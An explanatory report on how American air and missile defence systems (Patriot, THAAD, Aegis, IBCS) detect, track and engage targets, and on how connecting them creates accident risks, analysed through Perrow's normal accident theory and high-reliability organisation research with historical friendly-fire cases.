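# Integrated air and missile defence and the risks of connecting automated systems

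## The weapon systems and how they are connected

Integrated air and missile defence is the joint use of several sensors, weapons and command systems against aircraft, drones and missiles. No single weapon works against all of these. A small drone may fly at the speed of a car a few hundred metres up. A ballistic missile is launched upward by a rocket and then falls to its target along an arc, and it may leave the atmosphere and come down at several kilometres a second. Armed forces therefore deploy different systems together and link them, so that a radar in one place can warn or aim a launcher in another. Because time is short, computers do most of the finding, sorting and shooting, and people supervise them. The links provide earlier warning and more chances to shoot, but an error in one system can also spread to the others. In the worst cases, the defences fire at a friendly aircraft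 or fail to fire at a hostile one.

Three American systems stand at the centre of the subject: the Army's Patriot and THAAD and the Navy's Aegis.

### Patriot, THAAD and Aegis

A ballistic missile's flight has three phases: boost, when its rocket burns for a minute or more; midcourse, when it coasts along the top of its arc, usually in space; and terminal, when it falls through the atmosphere to its target. Militaries sort these missiles by range: short (up to 1,000 kilometres), medium (1,000 to 3,000) and intermediate (roughly 3,000 to 5,000). Longer-range missiles fly higher and fall faster, so no single kind of interceptor (a missile fired to destroy an incoming one) suits them all.

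| System | Main targets | Where it intercepts | Radar | Interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Aircraft, drones, cruise missiles, short- and medium-range ballistic missiles | Inside the atmosphere, close to the place it protects | AN/MPQ-53 or AN/MPQ-65 | PAC-2, PAC-3 |
| THAAD | Short-, medium- and some intermediate-range ballistic missiles | Terminal phase, inside or outside the atmosphere, at 150–200 km | AN/TPY-2 | THAAD interceptor |
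| Aegis | Aircraft, cruise missiles, ships, submarines, ballistic missiles up to intermediate range | SM-3 in space; SM-6 inside the atmosphere | AN/SPY-1; AN/SPY-6 on the newest destroyers | SM-3, SM-6 and shorter-range types |

Patriot entered service in the early 1980s as a weapon against aircraft, and the Army later adapted it to ballistic missiles. Its fire unit, the smallest group of equipment that can carry out an engagement, is a battery with one radar, one control station and up to eight launchers. Only the control station is staffed, typically by three operators, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). The radar can track more than 100 objects. The briefing gives the radar's range as over 100 kilometres, but General James Mingus, then the Army's vice chief of staff, put it at about 85 kilometres both upward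 and outward, as quoted in *New Patriot Battalion To Bolster Guam's Defenses Within Months* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). The older PAC-2 interceptor explodes near its target and is suited to targeting aircraft. The smaller PAC-3 destroys a ballistic missile by colliding with it, a method called hit-to-kill.

THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense) covers a larger area and has no role against aircraft. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) System* (2026), the Army has eight THAAD batteries, each with about 90 soldiers, six launchers, 48 interceptors and one AN/TPY-2 radar. The same type of radar can also operate far forward without launchers, providing early warning to other systems.

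Aegis is a ship's whole combat system, made up of sensors, computers, displays and launchers. All but three of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry it, and land-based versions are in Romania and Poland. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes an automated system "from detection to kill", whose radar searches for targets, tracks them and guides missiles at the same time. Only some Aegis ships can defend against ballistic missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025) counts 49 such ships in December 2023, with 56 planned by the end of fiscal 2025. Their SM-3 interceptors collide with ballistic missiles above the atmosphere during midcourse, and their SM-6 interceptors can engage aircraft, as well as ballistic missiles in the last phase of flight.

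### An engagement, step by step

All three systems follow much the same sequence of steps, and people do more of the work in some steps than in others.

Detection is almost entirely automatic. The radar sends out pulses, and its computer picks out echoes that look like aircraft or missiles and filters out hills, rain, birds and stray radio signals. The crew influences detection beforehand by choosing where the radar stands, which part of the sky it searches and what its settings are.

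The computer uses repeated radar echoes to build a track, a running estimate of one object's position and motion. It predicts where the object should be next, compares the prediction with the new measurement and moves the estimate part of the way toward what the radar measured. For a ballistic missile, the same calculation also gives a launch point and an impact point. When reports arrive from several sensors, the computer must also decide which of them describe the same object, a task called track correlation. It usually matches reports that are close in position, speed and direction. The computer can record one aircraft as two tracks if the test is too strict, or merge two aircraft into one track if it is too loose. Either mistake, or bad echoes at the start, can produce a false track, which corresponds to no real object or describes a real one as something it is not.

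Next, the system classifies the object as a type such as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or a missile that homes in on radars. It uses speed, height and path to do this, so it may misclassify any other object that moves like a missile.

Identification means working out whose the object is. The machine sends a coded radio question, called IFF (identification friend or foe), and a transponder on a friendly aircraft returns a coded answer. A correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft is also silent if its transponder has failed, is switched off or holds the wrong code for the day. The computer can also check whether the object keeps to an agreed flight corridor. People add information that sensors can't supply, such as word that a patrol is returning early.

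*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how work is divided between Patriot's radar and the people who use it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s. In his account, the radar detects and classifies objects, while people supply outside information, judge whether an object is a valid target and apply the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when force is allowed. The decision to fire then depends on the system's mode.

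After that decision, the system takes over again and chooses when to launch. The radar tracks both the target and the interceptor, which sends data back to the ground as it flies. A PAC-3 interceptor turns on its own seeker near the end of its flight. During the flight, the operator can only abort the missile, and has seconds to do so. The radar then checks whether the target is still there, which can be hard to tell among the fragments of a collision, and the crew and computer decide whether to shoot again.

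### Who gives permission to fire

Patriot has two modes, which the same crew operates from the same screens. In semi-automatic mode, the system tracks and classifies objects, sends an IFF query and recommends a shot, but fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to counter a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, and the tolerance for mistakes would have been high in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where targets can be hard to identify. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the logic while it runs. Patriot units were first instructed not to use it. That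 changed with ballistic missiles, which Hawley says leave too little time for semi-automatic operation, and in 1991 crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi missiles.

It is not entirely clear whether the Army still uses automatic mode. The Congressional Research Service states that the Army gave it up because of past friendly-fire incidents, though the system still has the capability. Nine years earlier, Hawley wrote that ballistic missile engagements require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. The later statement is the better guide to current practice, but Hawley's point about time still applies, because an operator who has a few seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is formally in control but has little chance to check it. The operator may also lack the authority to approve a shot. According to Hawley, the Air Force held engagement authority for every Patriot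 shot in 2017.

Aegis crews have finer control over what they delegate. Before or during a mission they enter rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that tie a description of an object to a reaction. A rule might cover any object that comes from a given direction, flies below a given height and above a given speed, and gives no IFF response. The reaction might be to label the track hostile, alert the crew, propose a shot or fire. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, the Navy's specification for manuals on combat systems in general, describes crews inserting doctrine "to adjust and select automated system reactions" and distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. A captain can therefore hand over the defence against sea-skimming missiles to the system and keep every decision about aircraft. People make the judgement when they write the rule, before the object appears, and the rule then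 applies to anything that fits the description.

Aegis also has a physical lock, a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the launchers. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Naval War College paper, opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer whose launchers are disabled by this switch and whose Aegis system needs an operator's permission to fire. Montgomery, a Navy commander, describes keeping a person in the loop as standard peacetime procedure and argues that it could use up the few seconds a ship has to respond. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot and Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology very differently, depending on doctrine, training and certification. The equipment alone therefore does not determine how automatic a system is in practice.

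### Three degrees of connection

Connections between these systems differ in how much the receiving side still does for itself.

The loosest kind of connection passes only a warning or a cue, which tells another system where to look. These messages travel mainly through C2BMC (Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications), the network that joins American missile-defence sensors and weapons around the world. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for fiscal 2025, reports that Aegis, THAAD and Patriot can each give or accept cues through it. C2BMC also tells certain radars where to search, including the forward-based AN/TPY-2. A cue saves time because a radar finds a target sooner when it concentrates its energy on one patch of sky than when it sweeps the whole sky. The receiving system still has to find the object with its own radar, track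 it and classify it. A bad cue mostly wastes radar time and attention, although a crew that expects a missile may be more likely to believe it sees one.

In the second degree of connection, systems share a picture of the air. Ships, aircraft and ground units do this through Link 16, a coded military radio network whose members transmit in turn, in slots of a few thousandths of a second. Each member broadcasts its own position and identity, which gives the others a second way to recognise friends. For every other object, the unit with the best data is supposed to report the track under a common number while the rest stay quiet, so that each aircraft appears only once on everyone's screen. Link 16 carries finished tracks with their labels attached, refreshed every few seconds. This is good enough for understanding a situation but generally too coarse for steering an interceptor. Sharing tracks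 also spreads errors further, because if one ship wrongly marks an aircraft as hostile, the mark can appear on the screens of crews who never examined the evidence.

The tightest kind of connection lets one system's sensor guide another system's weapon. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability is the classic example. Ships and radar aircraft that carry it exchange raw radar measurements instead of finished tracks. Each then runs the same calculation on the pooled data, so all of them should produce the same composite track. That track is precise enough to aim a weapon, so a destroyer can fire at a cruise missile that is hidden from its own radar by the horizon but visible to an aircraft overhead.

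Aegis can use another sensor's data against ballistic missiles in two ways. In launch-on-remote, the ship fires on that data and its own radar takes over later. In engage-on-remote, the ship relies on outside data for the whole engagement. Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, told Congress in 2020 that engage-on-remote gave "a seven-fold increase in missile defense coverage" over a ship working alone. The Congressional Research Service repeats this figure without showing how it was calculated. Coverage increases because an interceptor can often fly further than its ship's radar can usefully track a small warhead. The Army uses the newest Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, with THAAD for the same reason. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, describes the benefit in its *THAAD Media Kit* as an earlier launch and a longer flight.

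IBCS (Integrated Battle Command System) extends the idea to the whole of the Army's air defence. Traditionally, a Patriot battery's radar serves only its own control station and launchers, and if the radar fails the launchers are useless. DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)* describes how IBCS instead uses interface kits to connect Patriot radars and launchers, and the smaller Sentinel surveillance radars, to a common fire-control network. Relays extend the network's range, and soldiers direct sensors and engagements from operations centres that are no longer tied to one radar. In *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, Williams (2026), technical director of the Army office that manages IBCS, sums up the principle as "any sensor, best weapon". The software merges all the sensor data into one air picture and works out which weapon suits each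 threat, saving expensive interceptors for the hardest targets. If a node is lost, the network reroutes the data automatically.

Other services' networks can also connect to IBCS. Whetston reports in *Integrating Sensory Precision with Fire Control* that in a 2021 experiment the Army linked IBCS with its partners' "composite tracking networks", which pool radar data as the Navy's network does.

At this third degree, the receiving crew may not have their own radar on the target, and so may have no independent way to notice that the data are wrong. An error in a shared measurement can then affect a missile's guidance. The parts are more tightly coupled than with a cue or a shared picture, meaning that a fault in one affects another more quickly and there is less slack to absorb it.

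### One missile, three systems

Suppose a country fires a missile at an air base 1,500 kilometres away. An Aegis destroyer is under the middle of the missile's path, a THAAD battery is some way from the base, and a Patriot battery is beside the base. The rough figures here ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth. On the arc that needs the least energy, a missile of range R peaks at R/4, here 375 kilometres. It coasts for √(2R/g) seconds, or about nine minutes, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The missile arrives at a speed of √(Rg), or 3.8 kilometres a second. The sequence below is simplified, and real plans vary by region.

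1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket. A processing system called BOA combines their observations and sends C2BMC a missile event report, then a first track.
2. C2BMC sends a tasking message to a forward-placed AN/TPY-2 radar, telling it where to search. The radar finds the missile and returns a far more precise track. C2BMC has to correlate this with the satellites' track, so that one missile does not become two.
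3. C2BMC sends a cue to the destroyer and both batteries. A track message on Link 16 puts the missile on every crew's screen under one number, with its predicted impact point.
4. Somebody must decide who shoots. In most cases the defence plan has settled this beforehand and gives the ship the first shot, since the SM-3 can reach the missile earliest. The regional air defence commander can overrule the plan with a command message: engage, hold fire or cease fire.
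5. The ship's computer finds a possible intercept point. The captain, or an officer acting for the captain, authorises the shot, unless an active doctrine rule has already done so. The ship fires, perhaps on the remote radar's data, and sends an engagement status message telling the others that it has taken this target.
6. The SM-3 misses. The ship's crew assess the result, report in a second status message that the target survives, and decide whether there is time for another shot.
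7. The THAAD crew, whose radar has followed the missile since the cue, have the hardest choice. If they wait for the ship's verdict they may save an interceptor worth about $12.7 million. If they wait too long they lose the shot. They authorise a launch and send their own status message. This interceptor hits a piece of the spent rocket, and the warhead flies on.
8. The THAAD crew's next status message and an updated track go to the Patriot battery. At 3.8 kilometres a second the warhead crosses the zone that Patriot's radar covers in some 20 to 30 seconds. The computer classifies it as a ballistic missile, predicts an impact on the base and recommends a shot. An operator who already has authority from above approves it, and PAC-3 interceptors leave the launcher.
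9. The radar no longer finds a warhead. The battery reports the target destroyed, and all the systems drop the track.

By the seventh step the original missile has become a warhead, an empty rocket body and some debris, and three computers must assign the old track number to the same object. The status messages also have to arrive before the next crew runs out of time. If they do not, two systems shoot at the same object, or neither does. Deciding which system shoots at what is called engagement coordination. DOT&E lists its immaturity, together with interoperability, among the five main challenges facing American missile defence in fiscal 2025.

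### What is in service in late 2026

The two looser degrees of connection are routine. IFF and Link 16 have been in use for decades, and C2BMC relayed threat information between sensors and weapons during real attacks in fiscal 2025. Some of the tightest connections are also in service. The Navy has long operated its Cooperative Engagement Capability, and the Missile Defense Agency described launch-on-remote and engage-on-remote as proven in 2023. The PAC-3 MSE is fully integrated into American THAAD, according to an account quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

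IBCS is only partly fielded, and its status differs between the Polish and US armies. The U.S. Army's *Republic of Poland declares Full Operational Capability of IBCS-enabled PATRIOT AMD system* reports that Poland has declared its IBCS-equipped Patriot force fully operational. EDR Magazine's *Poland declares Integrated Battle Command System fully combat-ready*, on the same milestone, uses the manufacturer's wording that the system is still "planned for fielding" with American commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Williams, in February 2026, described IBCS as already fielded. These accounts can both be right, because the US Army began with three battalions, which would be a fifth of the 15 in the active force. Defense Daily reported that the rest must wait because Patriot units are in such demand that they can change equipment only between deployments.

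The Army has meanwhile been moving IBCS to regions where conflict is more likely. Army Times' *US Army ships its newest air defense tech to units in Asia, Europe* (2025) reported a plan to re-equip a Patriot battalion in Europe, and the U.S. Army's *Center supports battle command system from lab to field* (2025) described soldiers from Europe and South Korea preparing for the system. Every Patriot battalion is eventually to have IBCS, but for now older closed batteries remain in service alongside new networked ones.

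Guam, the American island in the western Pacific, is to have the densest connections. A battalion with Patriot and shorter-range launchers was due to form there in October 2026, with its weapons arriving over the following months. *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* (Pierce, 2025) describes an October 2025 test in which a unit with the same designation, 3rd Battalion, 43rd Air Defense Artillery, used IBCS to shoot down two cruise missiles. The plan for the island adds THAAD, a land-based Aegis and a new Patriot radar called LTAMDS, which covers all directions and by Mingus's figures reaches 300 kilometres. Against the missile in the example above, that range would extend Patriot's half-minute to well over a minute. DOT&E planned further operational tests of the unfinished radar in fiscal 2026 and a report to inform its early issue to Guam.

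The Army intends IBCS to replace the command posts of both Patriot and THAAD, according to Whetston. In 2024, however, DOT&E described a network of Patriot and Sentinel equipment. It listed LTAMDS and the shorter-range launchers also bound for Guam as future additions, but not THAAD. The Army also hopes to take over THAAD from the Missile Defense Agency by fiscal 2027, which would put THAAD in the same portfolio as Patriot and IBCS. The Navy plans to put the PAC-3 MSE, an Army interceptor, aboard some Aegis destroyers, with a first test on land in early 2027 and initial service in 2028. The ship's combat system would then control the interceptor, after software changes to both.

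## Why connected systems can fail when their parts work

Connecting air-defence systems creates new interactions between their parts, and these can cause an accident even when every part does its job. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander this way. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a stray signal. The engineers had understood that signal to mean a touchdown, so the software treated it as one and shut the engines down too early. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the loss to distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system, because it depends on how the components affect one another. An engineer who examines a valve and finds it reliable still doesn't know whether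 the plant is safe.

An air defence system could shoot down an airliner even if its radar accurately reported an echo, its network delivered the report on time and its launcher followed its programmed rule. More reliable components would not prevent this kind of accident, and two schools of thought about organisations disagree about how much other measures could help.

### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

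The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic view after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Designers therefore add alarms, backups and other safeguards. Occasionally, though, two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine in a way nobody anticipated, get past the safeguards and baffle the operators. Perrow calls this a system accident, or a normal accident. "Normal" means that the possibility is built into the system, though such accidents may be very rare.

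The theory depends on two properties. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in unfamiliar or unplanned ways that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Coupling is the degree to which a change or fault in one part quickly affects another, and a tightly coupled system has little slack to absorb it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so its failures are easy to understand even when nobody can stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to adjust to surprises, which rarely do much damage. Perrow is concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, where operators lack the time they need to work out what is happening.

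The Three Mile Island accident, described by Scharre (2016) in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, shows how this works. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown it was closed. Pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed too. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one. According to Perrow, they could easily have handled any one of these failures on its own.

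Perrow does not count the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Bhopal chemical leak or the Chernobyl explosion as normal accidents, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes. Scharre uses the term more loosely and includes Challenger. The difference matters for air defence. If an army knows about a fault for years, does not repair it and then shoots down a friendly aircraft because of it, Perrow's theory in its strict form does not explain the accident.

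Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organisation sees the whole system. If the system is also complex, it needs local control too, because only the people closest to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that an organisation can fully have both. In air defence, a regional commander may know that a friendly patrol is returning early, while the battery's crew may know that their radar has been unreliable all morning. A safe decision requires both pieces of information within seconds.

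### Air defence measured against Perrow's criteria

Perrow lists eight marks of interactive complexity and six of tight coupling. The table applies them to the systems described earlier, though its judgements about fit are rough.

| Perrow's criterion | In air defence | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| **Interactive complexity** | | |
| Parts close together | Neighbouring batteries can pick up each other's radar signals, and friendly aircraft fly among the targets | Yes |
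| One part serves several functions | One radar searches, tracks and guides interceptors, and one shared track may serve several weapons | Yes |
| Interconnected subsystems | One unit's labels appear on another unit's screens | Yes, where units share tracks |
| Few substitutes | An SM-3 cannot do a Patriot interceptor's work, but IBCS lets one radar stand in for another | Partly |
| Feedback loops | Tracks steer radars, which then update the tracks | Yes |
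| Multiple, interacting controls | Firing modes, pre-set rules and orders from above all affect the same shot | Yes |
| Indirect information | Crews see symbols on a screen instead of the aircraft | Yes |
| Limited understanding | Engineers understand radar well, but cannot test every mix of software, settings and jamming | Partly |
| **Tight coupling** | | |
| No delay possible | Patriot may have 20 to 30 seconds against a ballistic missile, but minutes against a distant aircraft | For missiles |
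| Fixed sequence | A system must detect and track an object before it can shoot | Yes |
| Only one method | Aegis, THAAD and Patriot may each get a shot at the same missile | Often not |
| Little slack in supplies and staff | A THAAD battery has 48 interceptors, and a Patriot control station has about three operators | Yes |
| Buffers exist only by design | Planners must arrange the layers of defence beforehand | Yes |
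| Substitutions exist only by design | One system's radar cannot aim another's launcher without a purpose-built interface | Yes |

Defence against ballistic missiles meets most of the criteria. Defence against a slow aircraft at long range is less tightly coupled, because the crew can ask questions and wait for answers. Perrow's chart puts military early warning among the most complex and tightly coupled systems. The article also names missile defences in outer space as a possible recent addition to the risky systems.

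However, a high score on these criteria is weaker evidence than it looks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that Perrow never defines the two properties precisely and that his classification does not match the accident record. Nuclear weapons rank as complex and tightly coupled, yet none has ever detonated by accident. Mining ranks much lower but has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that the ratings might be circular, because a rough idea of how often an industry has accidents may have influenced where he placed it on the chart. In support of the theory, he cites a study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in plants.

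Leveson and colleagues would replace Perrow's single idea of coupling with several kinds, including coupling in time, data and control. This suits air defence better than Perrow's scheme. A cue couples two systems through data, but the receiving crew stays in control and can check the cue. When a ship fires and steers an interceptor entirely on another sensor's data, the ship and the sensor are coupled in all three ways.

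### What automation and an enemy add

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, applied Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets on their own. Patriot in automatic mode comes close, although a person watches it and can stop it, which is called supervisory control. Scharre argued that nobody can test every interaction in a complex weapon, so some failure will eventually occur. The damage then depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the weapon runs before someone corrects it. A weapon that needs permission for each shot pauses after every engagement, but an autonomous one could keep firing at the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. Other weapons with the same software might do so at the same time, whereas thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

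The claim that failure is inevitable doesn't establish how likely it is over a given number of encounters. If a weapon has a probability *p* of a serious error in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one error in *N* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches certainty as *N* grows for any *p* above zero. Over a million encounters, an error rate of one in a million gives a 63% chance of an accident, while one in a billion gives 0.1%. Failure is "inevitable" in both cases, but a commander would treat the two weapons very differently. Scharre acknowledges that designers often cannot predict the rate accurately, so the part of the argument about how far the damage could spread is stronger.

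An enemy makes the problem worse. Everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely, while in war somebody is trying to make the defence fail. Scharre lists six ways this adds to the risk:

- information is incomplete
- events move faster
- opposing automated systems interact in ways neither side foresaw
- the enemy may hack the system
- the enemy may feed it false data, which is called spoofing
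- the enemy may exploit its predictable reactions, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking

The last of these directly affects pre-set firing rules. If an enemy works out that a ship fires automatically at anything low, fast and silent, it can send cheap drones that fit the description and use up the ship's interceptors. An enemy also undermines the calculation above, because *p* is no longer a fixed rate. The enemy can search for a rare combination of faults, which in a reactor would arise by chance, and then repeat it.

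Scharre compares this with the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes. An automated programme sold shares unusually fast, and other trading programmes reacted. Prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. Exchanges responded with circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. Nobody can call a similar halt in a war, so armed forces have to build their own circuit breakers.

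Scharre's main safeguard is a person who must approve each shot. His example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported five American missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of only five missiles, and he reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov's check worked because he used knowledge from outside the warning system. The crews of connected air defences may lack such knowledge. They are different people, as Scharre's argument requires, but they may well make the same mistake if they all see a shared track with the wrong label.

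### The case for high reliability

The rival school began by studying success. *Organizing for Reliability* recounts that its founders looked for organisations that seemed disposed to fail but had not, and opened the project with a workshop aboard the aircraft carrier USS Carl Vinson. The best-known statement of their view comes from the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007), in *Managing the Unexpected*, describe high-reliability organisations as ones that work continuously under trying conditions and have fewer than their fair share of major incidents. They attribute this to five habits:

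- *Preoccupation with failure.* People treat any lapse as a sign that something larger may be wrong. An air-defence crew would report every occasion on which the system briefly labelled a friendly aircraft as hostile.
- *Reluctance to simplify.* People distrust the first explanation. An operator would ask what else, apart from a missile, could move like that.
- *Sensitivity to operations.* Leaders pay attention to what is happening on the front line, including tired crews and faulty equipment.
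- *Commitment to resilience.* The organisation practises recovering from surprises, such as the loss of a data link.
- *Deference to expertise.* Decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

Weick and Sutcliffe's main example of failure is a fire that officials lit in New Mexico in May 2000 to clear undergrowth. It escaped and caused $1 billion of damage. The fire's supervisor had correctly used a scale published online to rate its difficulty, but it was the wrong scale, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed. That night the inner edge of the fire would not go out, part of the crew left exhausted, and a dispatcher would not send replacements without asking a superior. Each of these signs was weak and drew a weak response. They argue that an alert organisation reacts strongly to such signs while the problem is still small.

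The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In his summary, quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), the optimistic theory holds that well-designed organisations can "compensate for well-known human frailties" and act more rationally than individuals. Its recommendations include leaders who put safety first, backup channels, local authority to act, constant training and learning from near misses. According to Purcell's review of *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan tested both theories on the American nuclear forces, using the Cuban missile crisis, the early-warning organisation and the crash of a B-52 bomber at Thule in Greenland. Later events, such as a 1973 nuclear alert, showed how much the forces had learned.

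Perrow, who was not a neutral judge, reports that the high-reliability theory fared worse. In Perrow's account, Sagan also found that groups within the military protected their own interests and often failed to learn from accidents, and that backups could do more harm than good. Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes Sagan's conclusion that the problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" and reflected inherent limits on safety. Sagan also wrote that the forces did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. Leveson and colleagues point out that the same near misses can be taken as evidence of luck or of a robust system.

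A long safe record, a single disaster or many near misses therefore cannot show which theory is right. A better test would compare many batteries that have the same equipment and see similar air traffic. If batteries with the habits Weick and Sutcliffe describe wrongly engaged far fewer aircraft per thousand hours of operation, the result would support high reliability theory. If batteries with and without those habits had similar rates, and investigators kept finding new combinations of faults, the result would support Perrow's theory. A fall in accidents after an army loosened the connections but left crews and training unchanged would also support Perrow's theory. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) makes a similar distinction between novel interactions and mistakes that operators allow to escalate, and adds a rival explanation based on how armed forces buy and develop software.

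The research on aircraft carriers is a poor guide to combat. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when, as Dulac and colleagues note, a crew could delay or divert an aircraft if anything looked wrong. Even the most junior sailor could call off a landing, but this authority covered only the safer choice. A Patriot operator has no equally safe choice, because firing may kill a friendly pilot and holding fire may let a missile through. The habits Weick and Sutcliffe describe are still worth having, and most require few resources, but the carriers' record does not show how much they would help a crew with 20 seconds to decide.

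### Five ways trouble spreads between air-defence systems

Suppose a radar's computer builds a track from bad echoes and labels it a ballistic missile, and the network passes it to other crews. If a second unit repeats the report, the first crew may take the repetition as confirmation. If such a report is ten times as likely when there is a missile as when there is not, two independent reports raise the odds of a missile a hundredfold, but one report and a copy of it raise them only tenfold. The crew cannot tell which situation it is in unless it can see where the reports came from.

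Systems that each work can still fail together when the data they share is late or missing. During a ten-second delay, an airliner flying at 250 metres a second moves 2.5 kilometres, and a warhead falling at 3.8 kilometres a second moves 38 kilometres. Computers correct for the delay by predicting each object's movement, but this works only if the object keeps to its path and the time attached to the report is right. A wrong time can make one aircraft appear as two tracks. Missing data can be as harmful, because a friendly aircraft that drops off the network stops reporting its position and may look like an unknown one.

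Connecting systems adds clocks that must be synchronised, and timing errors can be deadly even within one system. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Ding reports that specialists already knew about the problem and had written a correction, so this was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

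The effect of an order can depend on a setting that the person giving it may not know. Suppose a headquarters orders a battery to make its launchers ready. In semi-automatic mode, this prepares the battery to fire if someone then approves a shot. In automatic mode, the same order can launch an interceptor if the computer has already classified a track as a threat, which Scharre says happened in 2003. Similarly, the crew of one Aegis ship might mark a track as hostile only as a warning, while a second ship has a rule to fire at hostile tracks.

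A crew can receive information about the wrong aircraft if a system changes a track number without alerting them. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed it climbing. Ding describes a possible explanation, reconstructed by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. Another American ship was tracking the same airliner under a different number, and Aegis automatically adopted that number. The old number then went to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away, so when the crew asked about the old number, they would have received information about that aircraft. In that case, the computer had correctly matched the two tracks to one airliner but had not alerted the crew to the new number. Ding also gives another explanation, in which the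 crew mistook falling distance for falling altitude.

**Radars can interfere with each other** even without a data link, because they can pick up each other's signals. A radar works out an object's distance from the time its pulse takes to return. If it mistakes an echo of a neighbour's pulse for its own, a timing error of a thousandth of a second shifts the apparent distance by 150 kilometres. If the error changes steadily from pulse to pulse, the false echoes seem to move, and the computer may join them into the path of a fast-moving object. Ding reports that Patriot radars close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic missile paths, or "ghost tracks". Interference also probably caused a false track that led to one of the 2003 shootdowns. A network can then pass a ghost track to units too far away to have picked up the interference themselves.

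**Shots duplicated or left out.** Suppose ten launchers, each with one interceptor that always hits, defend against ten missiles. With perfect coordination, no missile gets through. Now suppose the launchers cannot communicate and each picks a target at random. The chance that a particular launcher does not pick a particular missile is 9/10, so the chance that none of the ten picks it is (9/10)^10, or about 35%. On average, about 3.5 missiles are left untargeted, while 2.6 are targeted by two or more interceptors. Even if each launcher has a second interceptor and again picks at random, an average of about 1.2 missiles are left untargeted.

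Real crews do not choose targets at random, so they may do better or worse than random choice would. They may do nearly as well as a coordinated force if planners assign each launcher its own sector of the sky. But if all ten computers follow the same rule and pick the most dangerous missile first, all ten may shoot at one missile and leave the other nine. Better communication can help only if status messages arrive in time, as in the earlier example of one missile and three systems.

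### One bad track behind two layers

Armed forces often answer such risks by adding layers of defence, so that a second system can stop whatever the first misses. Suppose two layers each stop 80% of the missiles that reach them, and their failures are independent. The first lets through 20%, and the second lets through 20% of those, so 4% of the original missiles reach the target.

Now suppose that both layers rely on one shared track, which is missing or badly wrong for 5% of missiles. Neither layer can stop those. The layers let through 4% of the other 95%, as before, which is 3.8% of all missiles. The total leakage is therefore 8.8%, more than twice the original 4%. A third layer of the same quality would cut the leakage to 0.8% if the layers failed independently, but with the shared track, no number of layers could bring it below 5%.

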